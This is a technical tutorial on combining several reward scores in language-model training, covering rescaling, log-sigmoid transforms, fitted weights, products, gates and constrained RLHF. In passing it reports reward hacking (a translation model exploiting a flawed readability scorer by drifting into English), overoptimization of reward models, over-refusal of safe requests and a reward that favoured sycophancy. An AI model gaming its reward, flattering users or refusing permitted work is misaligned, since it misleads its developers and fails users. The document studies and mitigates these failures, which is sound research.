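In a weighted sum, how much each component matters depends on the units of its scores as well as its weight. A format check returns 0 or 1, a grading model might use a scale from 0 to 10, and a Bradley-Terry reward model can produce any number.

### Weight times spread

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so only the differences between their scores matter. If $\bar r_k$ is the average score on objective $k$ for one prompt, a response's combined reward differs from the average by

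$$R-\bar R=\sum_k w_k\,(r_k-\bar r_k).$$

The typical size of each term is $w_k\sigma_k$, the weight times the standard deviation of that score. With equal weights, a helpfulness score with a standard deviation of 2.0 counts 20 times as much as a safety score with a standard deviation of 0.1. Giving safety 20 times the weight would make the two count equally.

A score's nominal range can be a misleading guide to its influence on the total. A 0–10 grader that gives nearly every response an 8 has almost no influence because its scores barely vary, while a pass/fail check scored 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half the responses pass.

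Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the same point as a correlation. For very large groups, the correlation between a component reward (with its weight already included) and GRPO's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_R},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the sum. If helpfulness and safety are uncorrelated in the example above, the correlations are 0.999 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety. If the two scores conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, the figure for safety drops to −0.46. Training then favours less safe responses, even though the reward includes a safety score. Giving both scores the same standard deviation would raise safety's correlation with the advantage to 0.5.

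Ichihara and colleagues saw this happen when they trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. They added a score for accuracy to a score for readability, which varied more in the training run they plotted. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one sentence it returned simplified English, which scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A grading model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers equalised the spread of the two scores, this rose to 68.8%. The readability scorer was also flawed because it gave English text a high score, but the score's larger spread strengthened the incentive to exploit that flaw.

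### Ways to rescale a score

Developers can standardise each score $r$ before adding it to the others by computing $z=(r-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the score's mean and standard deviation. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardises three scores over each batch so that none dominates because of its scale. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) standardises two auxiliary rewards over each batch and adds them to its main reward, each with a weight of 0.1. A response one standard deviation above average on an auxiliary reward gains 0.1 points. The main reward keeps its original scale, so its influence relative to the auxiliary rewards still depends on how much it varies.

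The effect of standardising a score depends on which responses are used to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Suppose a score varies by 1.0 between prompts but only by 0.1 between responses to the same prompt. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation, about 1.0, leaves the useful differences, those between responses to the same prompt, at about 0.1. Standardising within each prompt's group avoids this but changes how GRPO weighs prompts. A third option is to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once on a fixed sample, but *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) warns that these values may no longer fit when the distribution of scores shifts.

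Standardising can also exaggerate the effect of rare events. If half of the responses pass a safety check, the standardised scores of a pass and a failure differ by 2. If 99% pass, they differ by about 10, so the penalty for a failure grows as failures become rarer. That may be desirable for safety, but standardising also increases the penalty for a rare but harmless formatting slip.

Developers sometimes choose the original scales deliberately. For example, a developer might subtract 5 points for revealing a customer's address and give at most 1 point for tone. Standardising each score separately removes this difference in scale. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a trajectory planner, raises a related objection to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can distort priorities encoded in the reward scales. Developers can preserve their priorities by standardising the scores first and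 then applying explicit weights.

Two other methods rescale scores within a set of candidates. Min–max scaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, so a single outlier can squeeze the rest together. For example, scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 5.00 become 0, 0.002, 0.004 and 1. Replacing each score with its rank avoids that problem but ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

Clipping limits each score to a fixed range, which stops an extreme score from dominating a sum. It doesn't equalise the spread of ordinary scores, and the policy has no reason to improve a score that is outside the range. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a smoother limit. It subtracts a reference response's score and applies the sigmoid function, which turns the difference between Bradley-Terry scores into the probability of beating the reference. Averaging over several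 reference responses makes the result more stable.

The table applies four methods to five scores, after subtracting the score of a reference response. The last row shows the log-sigmoid transformation.

| Method | Very poor | Poor | Same as reference | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from reference | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Standardised | −1.53 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.53 |
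| Clipped to ±2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Log-sigmoid | −4.02 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.02 |

The first three methods reward the step from very poor to poor as much as the step from good to very good, whereas the log-sigmoid rewards the former about nine times as much as the latter.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, started from the goal that a response should be good on every objective. They call a response good on an objective if a judge would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is

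$$p_k=\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry scores carry for each prompt.

The transformation then follows from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. To favour responses in proportion to $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability of being good, the reward has to be $\log p$. If the judgements on different objectives are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of being good on all of them is the product of the $p_k$. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

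$$u(x,y)=\sum_k\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

A sum of transformed scores therefore acts like a logical AND. Suppose response A has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 0.9 probability on harmlessness, while response B has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Sum of raw scores | Probability of both | Sum of log-sigmoids |
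|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | **0.81** | **−0.21** |
| B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 | −0.81 |

The raw scores tie because B's high harmlessness score offsets its low helpfulness score. With $\beta=1$, the transformed reward raises A's probability relative to B's by a factor of 1.8.

The slope of each transformed score is $1-p_k$, so for response B, a small gain in the helpfulness score raises the total 55 times as much as the same gain in the harmlessness score. Because the slope shrinks as $p_k$ rises, the transformation also reduces the incentive to exploit a reward model. With raw scores and $\beta=1$, raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as likely relative to its alternatives, compared with 1.01 times after the transformation. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish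 two such responses.

The reference score largely replaces the weight. If the helpfulness reference is lower, responses pass it sooner, and training then concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference when training on harmlessness alone. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 responses from the untrained policy. When they combined the two objectives with PPO, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because doing well on both is harder.

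Tests of the method used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the untrained policy's median on both objectives. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both with PPO and when choosing the best of up to 191 samples. Each response's two scores were also closer together. When the policy was trained on a single objective, transformed rewards reduced known shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

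The win criterion requires success on both objectives, so it favours a method designed for that goal. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the training reward models, so it may share their errors. Tests on helpfulness showed that both parts of the transformation are necessary. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction hurt performance.

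The independence assumption can also fail. If two scorers measure the same quality, their judgements always agree, and each gives a probability of 0.9, the joint probability is also 0.9. The formula gives 0.81 because it counts that quality twice, as an ordinary sum does.

### Setting weights by hand or by sweep

Once the scores are standardised, a developer can read the weights as exchange rates between them. Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 mean that one standard deviation of the first score is worth two of the second. But these rates don't determine how the trained model will behave. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like the policy that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce.

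In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, using pass/fail scores for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Lowering the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25, and dividing the rest equally between the other two scores, changed accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.7%. Average length fell from 701 to 650 tokens. These figures are averages over each run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints, so the differences between individual models may be larger.

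In a sweep, developers train a model for each of several weightings and compare the results. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Developers can narrow the search by saving many responses from the untrained model and checking which ones each weighting ranks highest. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best helpfulness weight for raw scores was 0.5 when choosing among samples and 0.6 for PPO, which suggests that this check can at least find approximately the right weights.

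### Fitting weights to comparisons

A third option is to collect examples of which response should win overall and fit the weights to them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI to correct a reward model that had learned only about helpfulness. They wrote a simplified set of example safety rules and broke it into yes/no propositions, such as that the response contains a short apology, a clear refusal or judgmental language about the user's request. A grading model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition was true of a response $y$. The total reward was

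$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

The policy was supposed to briefly refuse requests for criminal advice, respond to people in distress with empathy and answer harmless questions fully. Each type of response had its own set of 18 to 23 features, including summary categories such as "ideal" and "disallowed content".

To fit the weights, the team generated four responses for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The rules determined their order, so the team needed no human comparisons for this step. For every pair in which $y_a$ should beat $y_b$, the loss was

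$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big).$$

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If the helpfulness model gives a response with forbidden instructions 3 points and an ideal refusal 1, the refusal's score from the rules must be at least 3 points higher. Because the loss includes the helpfulness score, fitting adjusts the weights to that score's scale. The fit took a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category would have been enough. The main human work was labelling 518 responses to refine the grading model's instructions.

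The researchers then compared three large models trained with PPO. The table shows how experienced members of the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training data or reward | No unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | **98.1%** | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety comparisons | **100%** | 84.7% | 91.7% |
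| Helpfulness plus Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | **97.1%** |

The gain over the helpfulness-only model is small here, but it was much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot users. An automatic check found no unsafe content in 69.3% of the helpfulness-only model's responses and 96.0% of those from the model with Rule-Based Rewards. The comparison with human safety data partly reflects flaws in that data. The first model trained on the human data refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the data contained too few low-ranked refusals of safe requests to teach the reward model that refusing them was wrong. The team corrected this before running the comparison in the table, but the model still refused too often.

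Mu and colleagues also set the weights by hand on a smaller model. They gave the five summary categories values from 1 for ideal responses to −1 for disallowed content, and tested these values with and without multiplying them by ten.

| Weights | No unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | **93.7%** | **76.7%** |
| By hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
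| By hand, times ten | **98.6%** | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The small hand-set weights had almost no effect on style, probably because the helpfulness score outweighed them. Multiplying the weights by ten mostly fixed this but led to more unnecessary refusals.

Fitted weights can also reproduce biases in the comparisons. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in experiments. They asked each of three language models to rank responses according to the principles, then fitted a linear reward to the rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the principles discourage it. Because each criterion had its own weight, the researchers could see the error and make the weight negative. The model's ratings of poems and mathematical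 solutions then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like them.

One safeguard is to require weights on undesirable behaviour to be zero or negative. Gaebler and colleagues trained their policies only on the highest-scoring responses from fixed sets, so they didn't test whether the reward would remain reliable under reinforcement learning.

### Do weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front?

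No fixed weighted sum can reach the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. Maximising a weighted sum is like pushing a straight line against the set of attainable outcomes until it just touches, and a straight line can't touch the inside of a dent. Papers often make this argument, and Lu and colleagues give it as a reason for changing the weights during training, but it applies only if the front has non-convex parts.

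For policies that can choose at random, it has none. A policy's average score on objective $k$ is

$$J_k(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r_k(x,y),$$

which is linear in the probabilities. If a system uses policy $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, its average is $\lambda J_k(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_k(\pi_2)$. Every point on the line between two attainable outcomes is therefore attainable too, which makes the set convex. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that in finite decision problems with random policies, the attainable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces. Maximising weighted sums with positive weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy and no others. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same geometry in problems that run indefinitely.

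Lu and colleagues also point out that the objectives are non-convex in a neural network's parameters. This can prevent training from finding the best policy for a given weighting, and changing the weighting during training may help. But the set of outcomes that unrestricted random policies can reach is still convex.

The common claim does hold for some restricted classes of policy, such as those that always give the same response to a given prompt. Suppose a customer's question has three possible answers, scored on accuracy and friendliness. The first is accurate but rude (1, 0), the second is friendly but wrong (0, 1), and the third is mediocre on both (0.4, 0.4). With weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on friendliness, the combined rewards are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. One of the first two always scores at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the third.

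| Policy | Average accuracy | Average friendliness | Lower of the two averages | Average of each answer's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the second answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between them | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0 |
| Always the third answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |

If the policy has to give the same answer every time, all three answers are Pareto-optimal, but maximizing the weighted sum never selects the third. If the policy can choose between the accurate and friendly answers at random with equal probability, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5). Both averages are higher than the third answer's scores, so that answer is no longer Pareto-optimal. With many prompts, even a policy without randomness can get close to these averages by giving the accurate answer to half of them and the friendly answer to the rest.

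Ties remain a problem. At $w=0.5$, the first answer, the second answer and every random mixture of them earn the same combined reward. At $w=0.51$, always giving the first answer is best. A sweep over $w$ may therefore find only the two extremes, even though choosing between the answers by coin flip is also optimal at $w=0.5$. Qiu and colleagues recommend instead minimising the largest weighted shortfall of any reward from its best attainable average. With equal weights, this selects the coin flip.

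A KL penalty also breaks ties. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF* that when the penalty is subtracted from every objective, each weighting has exactly one optimal policy, and varying the weights covers the whole front. But equal steps in the weights can cover it very unevenly. Suppose the reference model gives each of the first two answers half the time and never gives the third, with $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy gives the accurate answer with probability 50% at $w=0.5$, 88% at $w=0.6$ and 98% at $w=0.7$. Equal steps from 0.7 to 1 would mostly produce nearly identical models.

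Although the coin flip's scores average (0.5, 0.5), each customer still gets either a rude answer or a wrong one. If a developer wants each answer to be balanced, the reward has to combine the scores within each answer nonlinearly before averaging. The last column of the table does this by taking the lower score, and only the third answer does well. The log-sigmoid transformation, products and gates also favour balance within each answer.

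## Multiplying, gating and constraining rewards

In a weighted sum, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. Other combination rules limit or prevent this. Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a question, with the following scores for helpfulness and safety.

| Rule | A (1.0, 0.45) | B (0.7, 0.7) | C (0.5, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average | **0.725** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
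| Product | 0.45 | **0.49** | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness if safety is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.50** |
| Strict priority for safety | third | second | **first** |

A has the highest average because its perfect helpfulness outweighs its poor safety. B has the highest product and the highest minimum because it has no low score. Only C meets the safety requirement.

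These rules also depend on the scorers' scales in different ways. Doubling every safety score doesn't change the product's ranking, but it makes A rank first under the minimum. If we instead add 1 to every safety score, the sum's ranking stays the same, but A ranks first under the product. A product therefore needs a zero that means "worthless", a minimum needs scores on a common scale, and a gate needs a cutoff that means the same thing for every prompt. Raw Bradley-Terry scores have none of these properties. They can also be negative, so a response that fails on both objectives, with scores of −2 and −3, would get a reward of 6 when they are multiplied.

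### Safe-completions: helpfulness times safety

OpenAI multiplied rewards together in the safety training of GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 had learned which requests to refuse, and this made them sensitive to wording. In an example from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about the circuit needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

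Safe-completion training scores the reply instead:

$$r=h\cdot s,\qquad h,s\in[0,1].$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a reply that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. A reply can earn a high helpfulness score $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's underlying goals and well-being. For example, a reply that explains a refusal and suggests safe alternatives can be indirectly helpful.

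Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0.1 and 0.6. An equally weighted average gives 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8, so the dangerous reply scores almost as well as the bare refusal.

OpenAI tested the method in two comparisons. The controlled comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model gave four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the responses.

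In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a response with concrete alternatives scores 3, so the scale partly measures the behaviour that the training rewarded. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

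Human reviewers also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | 87% | **90%** | 85% | **90%** |
| Response is more helpful than its rival's | 30% | **53%** | 32% | **56%** |

The remaining failures were milder. Reviewers rated a third fewer responses clearly unsafe from the safe-completion version than from its counterpart, and half as many from GPT-5 Thinking as from o3. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the automatic grader found moderate or high potential for harm in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

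None of these experiments compared the product with a sum. The safe-completion version had also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the results support the whole method rather than the formula alone.

### When a score is close to zero

Multiplying two scores scales any error in one by the value of the other. If the safety model overrates a response by 0.1, the reward rises by 0.09 when helpfulness is 0.9, but by 0.01 when helpfulness is 0.1. Safety errors therefore distort the reward most for detailed, capable answers, which may also be the most dangerous.

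Standardising rewards within a group can magnify small errors when the rewards are all near zero. Suppose four rollouts all give dangerous instructions and score 0.9 for helpfulness, and noise in the safety model gives them safety scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.009 for the first three and 0.027 for the fourth. After standardisation, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single good reply among three worthless ones. The same problem arises when four replies are safe but useless and the noise is in the helpfulness score. Rounding very low scores down to zero removes these false differences, but then the group provides no signal.

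A product of many pass/fail checks often has this second problem. If a response passes each of five independent checks half the time, the product is above zero only 3% of the time. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, saw the effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path. The benchmark's official score multiplies four checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, by an average of softer measures such as progress and comfort. Training with this score as the GRPO reward lowered the model's score from 0.651 to 0.612 on real scenes. Training with an equally weighted sum of the components, each standardised first, lowered it further, to 0.490.

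A different weakness of the minimum is that it rewards improvement only on the lowest score. Raising C's safety from 0.9 to 1 doesn't increase the reward while its helpfulness is 0.5. Noise also lowers the expected minimum. If B's two scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, it drops from 0.70 to 0.64.

### Gates and what they leave open

Meta used an early gate to train its Llama 2 chat models. As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, the developers had tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses, and the combined reward was

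$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s<0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety model's score and $R_h$ the helpfulness model's. They then applied the inverse of the sigmoid function and standardised the result to keep it in balance with the KL penalty.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the unsafe responses it missed would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone. On tagged prompts, helpfulness didn't count, so a useful safe answer got a higher reward than a bare refusal only if the safety model scored it higher.

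The formula also makes the reward jump at the cutoff. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. The gate can also give a response that fails the safety check a higher reward than one that passes. A perfectly safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05, less than the 0.14 for the response that failed. Setting the reward for all failures below the lowest reward for a pass would prevent this.

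Newer designs often gate an auxiliary reward on the primary one, for example a reward for brevity on correctness. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, study a gate that caps the auxiliary reward at the primary reward $p$ when $p$ is below 0.5:

$$r_{\text{aux}}=\begin{cases}\min(a,\,p) & \text{if } p<0.5,\\ a & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the auxiliary score before gating. A response with a primary reward of 0.2 and an auxiliary score of 0.9 thus gets only 0.2 for the auxiliary part. But the gate places no limit on responses that pass. One with a primary reward of 0.6 and an auxiliary reward of 1.0 totals 1.6, which beats 0.9 and 0.5, although its primary reward is lower.

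Standardising each component separately can strengthen the auxiliary reward further. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct and one has an auxiliary score 0.01 below the others, that rollout's total standardised score is −2.47. This is lower than the −1.87 that each wrong answer gets in a group with four wrong answers and four correct ones, where all the correct ones have full auxiliary scores.

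Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. They used gated rewards for length and, in writing, for a reward model's score. Removing the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. Their method keeps these auxiliary rewards and adjusts them only as much as needed to ensure that, within each group of responses, one with a higher primary reward never gets a lower auxiliary reward. In the default version, responses with the maximum primary reward also get equal auxiliary rewards. Across three models, the method had a higher average score than both dropping the gated rewards and seven other ways of computing advantages.

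### Constraints with a moving weight

A gate judges each response separately, whereas a constraint usually limits an average over the whole policy. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, then set the problem

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb E[C(x,y)]+d\le 0.$$

The constant $d$ sets how far below zero the average cost has to be. This limit needs a cost score with a fixed zero, which comparisons alone can't provide. Annotators therefore also labelled each response as harmful or harmless, and the cost model's loss pushed the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

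To enforce the limit, the method gives the cost a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy on $(R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. The weight rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while the policy satisfies it:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C.$$

In the third round of training, $\lambda$ started at 1, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and $d$ was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. If the average cost is −1, then $J_C=2$, the logarithm of $\lambda$ rises from 0 to $0.04\times1\times2=0.08$, and $\lambda$ becomes 1.083. Before this update, $R-\lambda C$ is 2 both for a response with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 and for one with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. After it, the first scores 1.92 and the second 2.08, so training favors the safer response. If the average cost stayed at −1, $\lambda$ would reach 1.62 after five updates.

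Dai and colleagues first wanted every response to satisfy the limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. They settled for requiring it on average, which can hide a few serious failures.

Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. The share of harmful responses on its evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Each round used new preference data, and the last two added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Safe RLHF still came out ahead in GPT-4's judgements.

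In principle, a fixed weight can often work as well as a constraint, because the objective is an ordinary weighted sum for any given $\lambda$. The main advantage of a constraint is that developers can choose a limit they understand and let training find the weight. When the best policy within the limit is a mixture of two others, like the coin flip between an accurate and a friendly answer, the multiplier may oscillate around the weight at which those two score equally.

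### The point where a reward stops helping

A constraint can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One component reward measured the response's word and phrase overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they averaged several other measures of language quality and diversity.

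They first trained on each component alone, without a KL penalty. The evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the component's value at the peak its proxy point, since beyond it a higher reward no longer meant better responses.

The two components were correlated, so the team also fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both. It peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, and limits based on this joint peak worked better than limits based on the separate points. Developers therefore can't safely combine rewards using limits measured for each reward in isolation.

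Moskovitz and colleagues tested several ways of using the limits. Their best method kept the policy close to the reference model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. The multipliers could become negative, so that training pushed a reward down if it exceeded that point. The method outperformed ordinary PPO with tuned weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower made the final results worse.

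Finding the proxy points took ten training runs, although a search that adjusted the limits within a single run also did well. Both approaches need an evaluation that remains reliable even when the rewards are misleading. The experiments used a small model, two rewards and automatic measures of quality, so it is unclear how well the results apply to current assistants. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model and used the most conservative proxy point from several runs.

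### Later constrained methods

Several successors change how strictly training enforces the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the model under a cost limit stricter than the real one, then checks with high confidence that the finished model meets the real limit. This guards against models that appear to meet the limit only through sampling luck. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning.

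Other papers replace or stabilise the multiplier. *L3Ms* (2024) uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as the policy approaches the limit, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues had noted that standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the successive policies, not for the final policy, which is the one developers would release. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the final policy's convergence in problems with several limits.

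Girgis and colleagues added constraints to GRPO. In the driving task, they required the policy to pass three of the checks 99% of the time and used the softer measures as the main reward. The official score rose from 0.651 to 0.774 on real scenes and from 0.444 to 0.516 on synthetic ones. They standardised each component before applying the multipliers. When they instead combined the rewards before standardising, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the policy still missed the target.

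Constraints can also fail to protect a difficult objective. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) found that when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with Lagrange multipliers, accuracy still fell while conciseness and clarity improved.

### Strict priority orders

A strict priority order, or lexicographic order, compares responses on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Continuous scores almost never tie exactly, so the lower-priority objectives would have almost no effect. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.901 would beat one with 0.900 even if it was much less helpful. Practical versions therefore use pass/fail checks or treat all scores above a threshold as equal.

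*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent strict priorities. Large weights can preserve the priority order for individual responses if the scores come in steps. For example, if safety $s$ is 0 or 1 and helpfulness $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the sum $2s+h$ ranks every safe response above every unsafe one. But training maximises the average reward, and a one-percentage-point increase in unsafe responses lowers that average by only 0.02. A policy that makes this trade for a 0.03 gain in average helpfulness would therefore earn a higher reward.

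A priority rule can easily have the opposite effect from the one its designers intended. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to propose scientific ideas, uses a checklist of five primary and four secondary criteria. Its published formula counts only the primary criteria if an idea meets at least four of them, and counts all nine otherwise. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore scores 7, but would score only 4 if it met one more primary criterion. Awarding 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would fix this, because all four secondary criteria together would be worth less than one primary.

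Training can enforce priorities among objectives without building them into the reward. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang and Campos (2026) use specialist models for objectives such as correctness, reasoning quality and brevity to teach one student model. For each student response, the method finds the highest-priority objective on which the response falls short and uses that objective's specialist as the teacher. It then removes the parts of the correction that work against higher-priority specialists. In tests on three mathematics benchmarks with 30-billion-parameter models, this preserved the top-priority skills better than the other methods tested.

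### Choosing a rule

Few experiments compare multiplying, gating and constraining rewards under otherwise equal conditions, so the choice depends mostly on what the scorers can measure and which failures developers can accept.

| Rule | What speaks for it | When to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | It gives a signal on every objective and is easy to adjust | One serious failure should disqualify a response |
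| Product | It rewards balance and leaves no credit for a response that scores zero on any objective | Scores can be negative, or many responses score near zero |
| Minimum | It directs training to the weakest quality | The scales differ, or the lowest score is mostly noise |
| Gate | It states a clear requirement for each response | The scorer is unreliable around the cutoff |
| Constraint | Developers can set a target rate or average instead of a weight | A single violation is unacceptable |
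| Strict priority | Lower objectives can't buy a loss on higher ones | The top objective has a continuous, noisy score |

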